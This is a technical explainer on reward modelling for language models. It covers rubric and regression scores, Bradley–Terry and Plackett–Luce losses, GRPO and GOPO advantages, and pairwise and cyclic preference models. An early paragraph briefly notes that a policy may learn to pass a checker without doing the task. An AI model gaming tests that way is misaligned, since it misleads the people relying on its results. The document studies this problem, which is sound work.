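Here $z_k$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. For the student's email, a rubric might give 2 points for an apology, 2 for a new date and −2 for a dismissive tone. The full apology then scores 4/4 = 1, the apology without a date scores 0.5, and the brush-off scores −0.5. Unlike a learned rating, this score shows where an answer lost points, but criteria missing from the rubric don't affect it.

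A program that checks answers applies the same standard every time, and its pass or fail needs no interpretation, although a policy may learn to pass the test without doing the task. Developers can also train a model to predict the verdict for problems that have no checker. Liu and colleagues give the standard loss as $-[z\log p+(1-z)\log(1-p)]$, where $z$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and $p$ is the predicted probability of a pass. The prediction is a graded score, even though the labels have only two values.

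### What an absolute scale permits

Suppose a developer wants to show users only answers that score at least 3. If the candidates score 4, 2 and 1, the first qualifies. If they score 2, 1 and 1, none does, and the system can try again or report that it has no good answer. A ranking reward model would identify a best answer in both cases, but it wouldn't show that the second set was bad.

An absolute scale also allows comparisons between prompts, for example to find the questions on which a model does worst. Wang, Dong and colleagues point out that Bradley–Terry scores don't support this, because they include an arbitrary constant that can differ from prompt to prompt. An answer that scores 4 on one prompt may therefore be worse than one that scores 2 on another.

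Labellers' choices can provide a threshold for acceptable answers if labellers may reject every candidate. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) treats rejection as one more option and fixes its reward at zero, so a positive score means an answer is acceptable for that prompt. In this model, a labeller shown a single answer with a reward of 1 would accept it with probability 0.73. The standard of acceptability can still vary between prompts, so answers to different prompts can have the same score but differ in quality.

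### How absolute the scale is

A regression model's scale depends on how consistent its training ratings are. Wang, Dong and colleagues measured agreement between HelpSteer2's raters with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was initially 0.47 for helpfulness and 0.17 for coherence. They clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable raters and kept only the three ratings of each answer that agreed most, which raised the figures to 0.71 and 0.39. Removing answers on which raters still differed widely raised them to 0.79 and 0.43. In all, they excluded about half of the annotations. Some of the improvement therefore came from discarding disagreement, which left fewer answers that divide people in the training data.

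The ratings also depended partly on comparisons. Each labeller rated two answers to the same prompt one after the other, because Wang, Dong and colleagues found that this produced better-calibrated scores. This should make the gap between the two answers more reliable, but a 3 for a simple question may still not mean the same as a 3 for a hard one, since labellers may reasonably expect less of an answer to a hard question. Shen and colleagues make a similar objection to rubric scores: without a reference answer, the same number may reflect different standards for different prompts or judges. Squared error fixes the level of the scores only relative to the standard the raters used.

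Even with consistent ratings, the predictions may be poorly calibrated. A model is calibrated if the answers it scores 3 receive an average rating of 3. If it scores every answer one point too high, it still ranks them perfectly, but a threshold of 3 accepts answers with an average rating of 2. RewardBench doesn't measure calibration, only whether the chosen answer scores higher than the rejected one, so the largest HelpSteer2 model's 92 per cent accuracy on its main categories isn't evidence that a threshold would work.

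Even a well-calibrated reward model may not allow a useful threshold. Suppose half the answers in a set deserve a rating of 4 and half deserve 0, but the model can't tell them apart. Predicting 2 for every answer minimises squared error. These predictions are calibrated on average, but a threshold of 3 rejects all the good answers.

### When answers get the same score

Coarse scales often give unequal answers the same rating. When Wang, Dong and colleagues converted their training ratings into pairs for DPO, they discarded nearly three in ten pairs because both answers had the same helpfulness score, leaving 7,221 of about 10,150. Scores can also cluster near the top of the scale as models improve. HelpSteer2's average coherence rating was 3.64 out of 4, up from 3.30 in the previous version of the dataset, which left little room to distinguish good answers from better ones.

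Ties are especially harmful in GRPO, where a reward affects training only through the answer's advantage, which is how many standard deviations the reward is above or below the group's average. A positive advantage makes the answer more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. Suppose four answers deserve 4.4, 4.1, 3.9 and 3.6, but the judge uses whole numbers and gives all four a 4. Every reward then equals the mean, and the standard deviation is 0. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so all four advantages are 0 and the rewards contribute nothing to the policy update. The unrounded scores would have given advantages of 1.37, 0.34, −0.34 and −1.37.

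The result would be the same if all four answers scored 0, so GRPO can't use the fact that every answer is bad. REINFORCE with a baseline of 3 would instead count each score of 4 as one point better than usual and make all four answers more probable.

GRPO also discards the size of a difference when only one answer has a different score from the rest. Scores of 4, 4, 4 and 3 give advantages of 0.58 for the first three answers and −1.73 for the last, and so do scores of 4, 4, 4 and 0. If the 3 is a judge's random error, it affects the policy as strongly as a complete failure would.

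Combining a judge's score with another signal doesn't help if the judge gives every answer the same score. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves this for a reward that combines a judge's score for a reasoning trace with a test of whether the trace leads to successful execution. If the judge gives every trace in a group the same score, only the probability of success affects the ranking.

A finer rating scale can help even if the judgements are no more accurate. Zhang and colleagues used GRPO to train two small Qwen models on medical and scientific questions. The judge either marked each criterion as true or false, or rated it from 0 to 10. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings, and the share of groups in which every response tied in seven. Training with ratings gave the higher average score in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with the stronger judge,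 though many of the differences were small. That judge's ratings matched the reference labels less often than its true-or-false verdicts did, so the benefit probably came from having more differences to learn from.

Another remedy is to show the judge the whole group. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on difficult translations between Chinese and English. The judge had to prefer an expert's translation to a machine's. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 51 per cent of the time when it scored translations separately and 89 per cent when it scored them together. A tie counted as a failure, so the judge didn't necessarily prefer the machine's version in the 49 per cent of cases it failed when scoring separately. Joint scores apply only within their group, so this method gives up the absolute scale.

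Shen and colleagues also found that comparisons worked better for training. With the same judge and the same way of combining criteria, policies averaged 57.9 on four benchmarks when the judge scored answers separately and 63.0 when it compared them in pairs. The advantage may be smaller under an independent test, because the judge that provided the rewards also graded the benchmarks, and more than half of the gain came from AlpacaEval 2, which also compares answers in pairs.

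### Absolute scores from pairwise labels

PaTaRM and IRPM both train generative models that score one answer at a time. They use each labelled pair of answers to compute rewards for the model's written assessments.

In PaTaRM, the reward model scores the chosen and rejected answers separately, several times each. It uses fixed criteria for the type of task and others that it writes for each prompt. An assessment of the chosen answer earns a reward if its score is above the rejected answer's average, and an assessment of the rejected answer earns one if its score is below the chosen answer's average. The reward is 1.2 for a margin of up to two points and 1.4 for a larger one. For example, if the chosen answer gets 8, 8, 7 and 5 and the rejected answer averages 5, the four assessments of the chosen answer earn 1.4, 1.4, 1.2 and 0. Reinforcement learning then makes assessments like the last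 one less likely.

Jian and colleagues compared PaTaRM with a Bradley–Terry model that used the same data and the same 8-billion-parameter base model. PaTaRM was less accurate on RewardBench (84.3 against 86.3 per cent) but more accurate on RM-Bench (78.7 against 70.3 per cent), which tests sensitivity to small errors and resistance to differences in style. They also used both models to pick the best of eight answers from a small Qwen model. PaTaRM's picks won 20.0 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4.1 nano's answers, while the Bradley–Terry model's picks won 14.7 per cent. With answers from the stronger GPT-4o mini, the two were almost equal. Training Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO with PaTaRM as the reward raised its average score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 40.1 to 49.2.

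*IRPM* uses a similar rule. Each assessment gets a reward of 1 if its score is on the correct side of the other answer's average and −1 otherwise, with an extra one-point margin for pairs in which labellers marked one answer "much better". A version that used the Bradley–Terry probability as the reward failed because the model could keep increasing its reward by pushing scores further apart after it had put the answers in the right order.

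With the same 21,000 pairs and a 32-billion-parameter base model, IRPM averaged 77.1 per cent on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs. A Bradley–Terry model reached 71.6 per cent and a model trained with squared error 68.9 per cent. The squared-error result is weak evidence about training on ratings, because the labels recorded how much better one answer was, not how good each was. IRPM gave tied scores to 8.2 per cent of pairs across its benchmarks. Averaging eight assessments per answer cut this to 0.47 per cent and improved accuracy, but scoring took eight times as much computation.

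Neither method fixes the level of the scores. Adding a point to every score for a prompt leaves the rewards unchanged, as it does a Bradley–Terry model's predictions. The starting level comes from the written grades and, in PaTaRM's case, from initial training on assessments by a larger Qwen model. Jian and colleagues tracked the 8-billion-parameter model's scores for a fixed set of answers during training. The average for chosen answers fell from 7.77 to 5.91 and then recovered to 6.66, while that for rejected answers fell from 4.54 to 2.04. The gap widened, as intended, but the average chosen answer would have passed a threshold of 7 at the start and failed it at the end. Developers who want to use a threshold with such a model would need to set it after training, using answers that people have rated.

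## Ranking reward models, which learn one score from comparisons

A ranking reward model can have the same design as an absolute one, a language model with a linear layer on top, but its labels don't include target scores. Training therefore needs a rule that links a pair of scores to a preference, usually the Bradley–Terry model.

### From scores to probabilities

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952, though Ernst Zermelo had studied it in the 1920s. Chess ratings use the same formula on a different scale. For two answers with scores $r_A$ and $r_B$,

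$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

where $A\succ B$ means that a labeller prefers A. The three answers to the student's email have scores of 2, 1 and 0. A therefore beats B with probability σ(1) = 0.73, B beats C with the same probability, and A beats C with probability σ(2) = 0.88.

The last figure follows from the other two. The odds of A over B and of B over C are each $e$, or about 2.7 to 1. Multiplying them gives odds of about 7.4 to 1 for A over C, a win rate of 88 per cent. If people preferred A to C only 60 per cent of the time, no three scores could reproduce all three win rates.

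### The loss and its gradient

Training looks for the scores that make the observed labels most probable. The probability of a whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of its labels, and taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum. Each pair contributes

$$\ell=-\log\sigma(\Delta),\qquad \Delta=r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})$$

The derivative of $\log\sigma(\Delta)$ is $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, so

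$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial r_{\text{chosen}}}=-(1-\sigma(\Delta)),\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial r_{\text{rejected}}}=1-\sigma(\Delta)$$

Gradient descent pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down with the same force, which equals the probability the model gave to the rejected answer being the better one.

| Gap Δ before the update | Probability of the label | Loss | Force on each score |
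|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.01 | 5.01 | 0.99 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A pair that the model already orders correctly with a gap of 5 has about one seventy-fifth of the effect of a pair with equal scores. This concentrates training on pairs that the model orders wrongly or scores about equally. Labelling mistakes do the most damage on easy pairs, because they produce a gradient with a magnitude of nearly 1 with respect to the score gap.

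The size of the fitted gap between two responses' scores depends on how much labellers disagree. If 73 of 100 labellers choose A over B, the loss is lowest when σ(Δ) = 0.73, which is a gap of about 1. If all 100 choose A, no finite gap minimises the loss, so the gap keeps growing until the developers stop training or something else limits it. Most pairs have only one label, so in practice the gaps depend on how the network generalises from similar pairs.

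The gradient with respect to the linear layer's weights is $-(1-\sigma(\Delta))(h_{\text{chosen}}-h_{\text{rejected}})$, where $h$ is an answer's representation. Suppose the chosen answer's representation is (1, 2), the rejected answer's is (1, 1), and the weights are (0.5, 1). The scores are 2.5 and 1.5, so $\Delta = 1$ and the gradient is −0.27 × (0, 1). Only the second weight changes, because the two answers have the same first feature. A feature that depends only on the prompt is always the same for both answers, so the labels provide no evidence about its weight.

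### Losses that use the strength of a preference

Two losses make direct use of graded choices, coded for example as $m=1$ for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better. The margin loss, which Meta used for Llama 2, subtracts this number from the gap. The scaled loss, which *HelpSteer2-Preference* introduced, multiplies the whole loss by it:

$$\ell_{\text{margin}}=-\log\sigma(\Delta-m),\qquad \ell_{\text{scaled}}=-m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

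For a "much better" pair with a score gap of 1, the size of the gradient is 0.27 with the ordinary loss, 0.88 with the margin loss and 0.81 with the scaled loss. At a gap of 4, it falls to 0.02 with the ordinary loss and 0.05 with the scaled loss, but is still 0.27 with the margin loss. The margin loss thus sets a larger gap for strong preferences, while the scaled loss counts a "much better" pair as three "slightly better" ones.

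The scaled loss and the margin loss can disagree about which answer is better. In the wedding toast example, suppose the six raters who enjoy the joke call toast A slightly better, while the four who find it cruel call toast B much better. The scaled loss gives A 6 × 1 = 6 votes and B 4 × 3 = 12, which puts B ahead by log 2, or 0.69. The margin loss puts A ahead by 0.40, almost the same as the 0.41 from plain choices. Under the margin loss, the gradient from one label can never exceed 1 in size, so the four raters can't outweigh the six however strongly they object. The matched experiments test which loss produces the more accurate reward model.

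### Rankings of several answers

Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, give two losses for a ranking. One splits the ranking into pairs and averages their Bradley–Terry losses. The other uses the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The labeller picks the best answer, then the best of those left, and so on, each time with probability proportional to the exponential of the score. For the order A, B, C, this gives

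$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{1}+e^{0}}\times\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+e^{0}}=0.67\times0.73=0.49$$

The reverse order has a probability of 0.02. With two answers there is a single choice, and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. The loss is the negative logarithm of the ranking's probability.

Multiplying the three pairwise probabilities instead gives 0.73 × 0.88 × 0.73 = 0.47. The result differs because the split treats the choices as independent, which leaves a probability of 0.13 for circular outcomes, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, that no ranking can contain. If all three scores start equal, the split loss pushes A up and C down equally and leaves B unchanged. The Plackett–Luce loss pushes A up by 0.67, B up by 0.17 and C down by 0.83. B rises because winning the second choice, between two, raises its score more than losing the first, among three, lowers it.

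InstructGPT's developers trained its reward model on rankings split into pairs. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and nine answers make 36 pairs. When the developers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, because each answer could appear in up to eight separate updates. They then put all the pairs from one prompt into the same update and averaged their losses. The model had to process each answer only once, and it predicted labellers' choices on unseen pairs much better.

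### The constant that comparisons leave open

Adding a constant $c(x)$ to every score for a prompt $x$ has no effect on the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\big(r_A+c(x)\big)-\big(r_B+c(x)\big)=r_A-r_B$$

The margin and scaled losses depend on the same difference between scores, so adding a constant $c(x)$ to every score for a prompt $x$ doesn't change them. It doesn't change the Plackett–Luce formula either, because the resulting factor of $e^{c(x)}$ cancels from the numerator and denominator. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt therefore can't determine the constant, so these scores can't be judged against a fixed threshold or compared between prompts, as scores on an absolute scale can.

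A trained network still outputs a number for each answer, and developers often choose the zero point by convention. InstructGPT's developers shifted all scores so that answers written by labellers averaged zero. Xiao and Zhu describe a penalty on $(r_A+r_B)^2$, which pulls the average score of each pair towards zero. Neither method makes the scores absolute, because a single shift for the whole model doesn't change the differences between prompts, and centring each pair on zero gives two terrible answers the same average as two excellent ones.

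The constant doesn't affect the policy that reinforcement learning aims for. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and show that equivalent functions have the same optimal policy under the KL penalty. This is because a policy's probabilities sum to 1, so adding 10 to every score adds 10 to every policy's expected reward, and the penalty doesn't depend on the reward. With β = 1, the three policies compared at the start had objectives of 0.70, 1.03 and 0.39. Adding 10 to every score would raise these to 10.70, 11.03 and 10.39, and the second policy would still be best.

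The constant can still add noise during training. If REINFORCE uses the average past reward over all prompts as its baseline, every answer to a prompt with a high constant looks better than usual. These errors cancel over enough samples, but computing a separate baseline for each prompt avoids them.

### Three premises and their objections

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives assumptions that would justify applying the Bradley-Terry model to human labels. Each answer has a fixed true utility, $r_A$ for answer A and $r_B$ for answer B. A labeller perceives that utility plus a personal bias, and picks whichever answer seems better. The difference between the two biases is drawn independently for each comparison from a standard logistic distribution. B then beats A only if the biases favour B by more than $r_A-r_B$, so A wins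 with probability $\sigma(r_A-r_B)$. A developer who uses the fitted scores to train a policy must also assume that the labelled pairs cover the answers the policy will give.

Ranking reward models assume that one score can represent everyone's preferences. People want different things, and the wedding toasts example shows how little a single score reveals about a divided group. A majority can even prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when each person's preferences are consistent. Pairwise preference models, unlike a single score, can represent such a cycle. The usual defence is that the score need only summarise the population, not describe any individual in it. That is reasonable, but preferences can be combined in different ways, and the developer chooses one of them by choosing a loss.

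**The noise is logistic.** Gaussian biases would give Thurstone's 1927 model, which replaces $\sigma$ with the cumulative normal distribution. The choice makes little difference for moderate gaps. If A beats B 73 per cent of the time and B beats C equally often, Thurstone's model predicts that A beats C 89 per cent of the time, while Bradley–Terry predicts 88 per cent.

A more serious problem is the assumption that the noise is equally large for every pair. Two long technical answers are harder to compare than two short emails. If the noise is twice as large as assumed, a true gap of 1 produces a win rate of 62 per cent, and the model fits a gap of 0.5. The extra noise only shrinks the gaps when every pair for a prompt is equally hard, but when some pairs are harder than others, the fitted scores are a compromise between the different gaps those pairs imply.

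Bradley–Terry works well for ranking chatbots on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Sun and colleagues cite 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, with more than 26,000 per model on average. Reward modelling typically has half as many comparisons as answers, because each answer appears in one pair. That is too few to estimate $N$ separate scores from random comparisons, which requires at least on the order of $N\log N$ comparisons, so a reward model must rely on similarities between answers.

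Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons and a sufficiently smooth true reward, a neural network's score gaps converge to the true ones. The guarantee is weaker for pairs where one answer is almost always preferred, because a small error in the probability then means a large error in the gap. For example, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.995 correspond to gaps of 4.6 and 5.3. The guarantee also applies only to answers like those in the reward model's training data, and a policy may move away from them as it trains.

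### When the scores depend on which answers were compared

If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the choice of pairs affects only how fast the scores converge. If it is wrong, even the ranking of the answers can depend on which ones were compared. The same is true of DPO's implicit reward. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, explain this by setting the gradient of the loss to zero. The best fit reproduces each answer's average win rate against the distribution of sampled answers, but not necessarily its win rate against any particular answer. Changing the distribution changes these averages, and therefore the gaps between scores.

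A third wedding toast shows how large this effect can be. Six raters in ten love toast A, the one with the joke, and the rest can't stand it, so it beats any rival 60 per cent of the time. Toast B is conventional, and toast C is a ramble that loses to B 90 per cent of the time. No three scores fit these win rates exactly. The table gives the best-fitting scores for two datasets, with A and B equally common in each.

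| Share of sampled toasts that are C | Average win rate of A | Average win rate of B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% | 50% | A, by 0.25 |
| 50% | 58% | 68% | B, by 0.46 |

The averages include comparisons of a toast with itself, which count as half a win. A and B swap places in the ranking when C makes up a quarter of the sample, even though no rater has changed their mind and raters still prefer A to B by 60 to 40 in direct comparison.

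The same thing can happen during training as the policy improves and stops producing answers like C. A reward model trained on comparisons of the policy's later answers can reverse the order of two answers that the policy gave all along. Munos and colleagues argue that a pairwise preference model is much less sensitive to this because it directly estimates how often A beats B.

### Whether the order is enough

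According to the arguments so far, a reward model should get the gaps between scores right. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that it needs only order consistency, which means giving the higher score to whichever of two answers is truly better. For picking the best of answers A, B and C, scores of 100, 3 and −7 would work as well as 2, 1 and 0.

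A simpler method is to label every chosen answer a win and every rejected answer a loss, train an ordinary classifier on single answers, and use its log-odds of a win as the score. But a good answer is labelled a loss if it was compared with a better one, so the score depends on which answers were compared, even when the Bradley–Terry model is correct.

Sun and colleagues compared the methods in more than 12,000 runs. They used six language models (two sizes of Gemma and one of Llama 3, each with and without supervised fine-tuning) and two Anthropic datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. They used an existing "golden" reward model in place of labellers, and varied the number of labelled pairs from 5,000 to 40,000 and the share of wrong labels from 5 to 38 per cent. They trained a small neural network with the Bradley–Terry loss, and trained a similar network and a set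 of decision trees as classifiers. They then used each trained model to pick the best of 500 answers, and scored the chosen answer with the golden model.

The classifiers usually did better, and their results fell less as labelling errors increased. Bradley–Terry was ahead only when fewer than about 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. Human labels probably have a higher error rate than that. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time, which implies an error rate of about 16 per cent if each pair had a right answer and the labellers made mistakes independently.

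However, these results provide little evidence about the premises of the Bradley–Terry model, because the simulated labels satisfied them. The golden model gave each response a single true score, and the probability of a correct label was a logistic function of the gap between two responses' scores. The classifiers' advantage must therefore come from learning better from limited, noisy data. It is uncertain whether this advantage would carry over to a large language model fine-tuned on human labels.

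The researchers also tried comparing answers to different prompts. These pairs trained better reward models than pairs from the same prompt, especially when the answers to one prompt were of similar quality. Labels for two similar answers are mostly noise, and two answers drawn at random were about as close in score as pairs chosen for their similarity. In principle, comparisons across prompts also determine how the constants $c(x)$ differ. But they would be harder for people to make than for the golden model, which could compare two numbers. A person would have to decide, for example, whether a polite email is better than a correct proof.

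Order consistency is enough for picking the best of several answers, which is how Sun and colleagues tested it. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also depends on the gaps between rewards, because they determine how far the policy should drift from the reference policy to get a better answer. For example, changing the rewards of A, B and C from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 1 and 0 keeps their order but changes which policy is better. With β = 1, the policy that always answers A now has an objective of 2.39, while the middle policy that used to beat it has 2.03.

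### Group normalisation and training on ranks

When GRPO normalises the scores in a group, subtracting the mean removes the constant $c(x)$, so the method suits a ranking reward model. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale. Scores of 8, 6, 4 and 2 give the same advantages as scores of 2.03, 2.02, 2.01 and 2.00, namely 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so GRPO pushes the policy equally hard in both cases. Yet under the Bradley–Terry model, the best answer would beat the worst 99.8 per cent of the time in the first group and 50.7 per cent of the time in the second.

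Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, propose discarding the spacing too. Their method, group ordinal policy optimisation, sorts the $G$ answers in a group by score and gives the answer in position $k$ an advantage of

$$2-(k-1)\,\frac{4}{G-1}$$

GOPO always gives the best answer an advantage of 2 and the worst −2, and spaces the rest evenly between them. With scores of 5, 1.2, 1.1 and 0.7, GRPO's advantages are 1.72, −0.46, −0.52 and −0.75, so only the top answer becomes more probable. GOPO's are 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2, so the second answer also becomes more probable. Ignoring the size of the gaps between scores helps if the 5 is a mistake by the reward model, but it loses information if the top answer really is that much better.

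The case for GOPO is that reward models learn from comparisons, so the order of their scores is more reliable than the magnitudes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that the raw scores have no inherent meaning, which is true of their level, but the gaps between them are log-odds if the Bradley–Terry model holds. The better argument for GOPO is that the model's assumptions often fail in practice, and a gap of 0.6 may reflect a real difference between some answers and none between others. Ranks don't solve that problem entirely, since GOPO gives the full range of advantages even to four answers that the reward model scores almost equally.

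Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summarisation, chat and instruction following, with eight answers per group. They used GPT-5 to compare the resulting policies' summaries and chat answers. For the largest model, GOPO won between 52 and 61 per cent of summarisation comparisons with GRPO at the same training step. In chat, its win rate ranged from 46 to 59 per cent and fell below half in 5 of 24 measurements. It also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

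Some of that speed may come from larger updates. Choi and colleagues calculate that the mean squared advantage is $4(G+1)/(3(G-1))$ times GRPO's, or 1.71 times for a group of eight, and note that this makes the policy drift from the reference faster. Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence would separate the benefit of ranks from that of larger updates.

*G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent test of GOPO on mathematics, using a reward model that scores the steps of a solution. With these scores as the main reward, GOPO averaged 37.1 per cent on seven benchmarks and GRPO 36.4, a difference too small to interpret from one training run each. Ranks were more useful when combined with a program that checked the final answer. Ranking every correct solution above every incorrect one, and using the reward model only to order solutions within each set, raised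 the average to 42.1. The best weighted sum of the same two signals under GRPO reached 39.5.

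## Pairwise preference models, which judge two answers together

A pairwise preference model takes both answers as input instead of scoring each separately, so it can fit win rates that no set of Bradley–Terry scores would reproduce. However, training a policy on it takes extra steps because it gives no score for a single answer.

### One input, two answers

Munos and colleagues trained a language model as a preference model for summaries. They gave it a text, two summaries and an instruction to output 1 or 2 for the better summary. They took one number from its output layer, turned it into a probability with the logistic function, and trained with the loss $-\log P(\text{chosen}\succ\text{rejected})$. This is the Bradley–Terry loss, except that the network computes the number inside the logistic function from both answers at once instead of subtracting one answer's score from the other's.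 When both models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on the same 92,820 comparisons, the preference model reached a test accuracy of about 78 per cent and the Bradley–Terry model about 76 per cent.

A coherent preference probability has to be antisymmetric, which means that swapping the answers turns $P$ into $1-P$:

$$P(A\succ B)=1-P(B\succ A)$$

The probability that answer A is preferred to answer B and the probability that B is preferred to A must sum to 1, so an answer compared with itself must get 0.5. The Bradley–Terry model always meets this requirement because swapping two scores only changes the sign of their difference, but a network that reads both answers together may not.

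Suppose a model reads the student's full apology (A) first and the apology without a date (B) second, and gives A a probability of 0.80. When it reads B first, it gives B 0.35, which leaves 0.65 for A. Changing the order alone lowers A's probability by 0.15. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces this position bias to the way language models process text. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the model can use the first answer when reading the second, but not the reverse. Shuffling the order of the training pairs reduces the bias, but the paper reports that the outputs remain highly asymmetric.

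In *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, Xu, Zuo and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) put both orders of each training pair in the same batch, so a model that always favours the first answer is wrong half the time. They also penalise the squared difference between the verdicts in the two orders, with a weight of 0.1. In the example, the squared difference is (0.80 − 0.65)² = 0.0225. When they use the model, they run it in both orders and average the results, which takes twice the computation but makes the verdicts exactly antisymmetric. A then gets 0.725 and B gets 0.275.

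On the company's own test data, the pairwise model agreed with the labels 68.3 per cent of the time with the answers in one order, 68.4 per cent in the other and 69.5 per cent after averaging. A model that scored answers separately reached 65.8 per cent. The training remedies had reduced position bias but not removed it, since accuracy on prompts unlike the training data was 74.4 per cent in one order and 70.5 per cent in the other. Averaging only matched the higher figure.

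### Preferences that form a cycle

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70 per cent of the time. If all three pairs are equally common, each answer wins half of its comparisons overall, so the best Bradley–Terry fit gives the answers equal scores and predicts 50 per cent for every pair. Its average loss is 0.69 per comparison. A pairwise preference model can predict 70 per cent, which lowers the loss to 0.61.

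A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even if no member's preferences do. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three raters rank three answers from best to worst as C, A, B; B, C, A; and A, B, C. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

Policies can also form a cycle when everyone agrees about the answers. Suppose nine answers are ranked from 1 (worst) to 9 (best). One policy gives answers 2, 4 and 9 equally often, a second gives 1, 6 and 8, and a third gives 3, 5 and 7. The 2–4–9 policy beats the 1–6–8 policy in five of the nine possible pairings. The 1–6–8 policy beats the 3–5–7 policy, and the 3–5–7 policy beats the 2–4–9 policy, by the same margin. All three policies have an average quality of 5, so a developer who judges each new version only by its win rate against the last could think the policy is steadily improving when its average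 quality hasn't changed.

### One vector for each answer

Comparing every pair is expensive. Eight answers make 28 pairs, or 56 readings if the model sees each pair in both orders, while a single-answer model needs only eight. The General Preference Model of Zhang and colleagues avoids this cost by reading each answer once and giving it a list of numbers, called a vector, in place of a single score. In the simplest version, A has the numbers $(a_1,a_2)$, B has $(b_1,b_2)$, and the log-odds that a rater prefers A are

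$$s(A\succ B)=a_1b_2-a_2b_1,\qquad P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(s(A\succ B)\big)$$

Swapping A and B reverses the sign of $s$, so the model is antisymmetric (also called skew-symmetric) by construction. If the second number is 1 for every answer, $s$ becomes $a_1-b_1$ and the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

When both numbers can vary, the vectors can point in different directions around a circle. Let A be (1, 0), B be (−0.5, 0.87) and C be (−0.5, −0.87), which puts them 120 degrees apart. The log-odds of A over B are 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87, and those of B over C and of C over A are the same. Each gives a probability of 0.70, so these vectors reproduce the cycle above. The full model uses several such pairs of numbers for each answer and weights them according to the prompt. With enough pairs, it can represent any antisymmetric table of log-odds.

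To test this, Zhang and colleagues built four cyclic datasets from UltraFeedback, which rates answers on several criteria. In one of them, honesty beats truthfulness, truthfulness beats helpfulness, and helpfulness beats honesty. The General Preference Model predicted every preference correctly in all four, while a Bradley–Terry model got between 50.0 and 62.9 per cent right. A model that gives each answer one score can get at most two of the three pairs in such a cycle right, or 67 per cent. The test used different pairs from the same dataset as the training, so the result shows that the model can represent cycles, but not whether it would recognise one among new answers.

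The model cannot always represent an answer that is better than all the others. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that with two numbers per answer, no answer can beat every member of a cycle. An answer beats only those less than 180 degrees ahead of it on the circle, and the members of a cycle are spread around the whole circle. Longer vectors help, but for any fixed length, there are still cycles whose members cannot all be beaten by a single answer.

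Their solution, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, adds an ordinary score to the cyclic part:

$$s(A\succ B)=(r_A-r_B)+(a_1b_2-a_2b_1)$$

Suppose A, B and C have scores of 0 and a fourth answer, D, has a score of 3. If the vectors have length 1, the cyclic part lies between −1 and 1, so D's log-odds against each rival are at least 2, and D wins at least 88 per cent of the time. On synthetic data with one dominant answer and a cycle among three others, the hybrid learned faster and ended up more accurate than a General Preference Model with four numbers per answer.

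### Whether real preferences cycle

The researchers constructed the cycles used in both cyclic tests. On ordinary benchmarks, being able to represent cycles brings smaller and less consistent gains. Zhang and colleagues report that the General Preference Model raised accuracy on RewardBench from 74.9 to 82.3 per cent with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, but only from 90.6 to 91.9 per cent with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison on RewardBench 2, a harder successor in which most questions involve choosing the best of four answers.

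| Preference model | Gemma, 2 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| General Preference Model (better of two sizes) | 56.4% | 70.1% |
| Hybrid (better of two sizes) | 57.6% | 71.0% |

With Llama, the hybrid gained less than a point over Bradley–Terry. Small design changes had effects of a similar size. For example, removing the limit on vector length from the larger Llama hybrid raised its average from 70.7 to 71.3 per cent. Even a large gain would not show that preferences cycle, because these benchmarks only divide answers into good and bad ones, so their preferences cannot form cycles. A gain would have to come from something else, such as the extra flexibility of a longer output.

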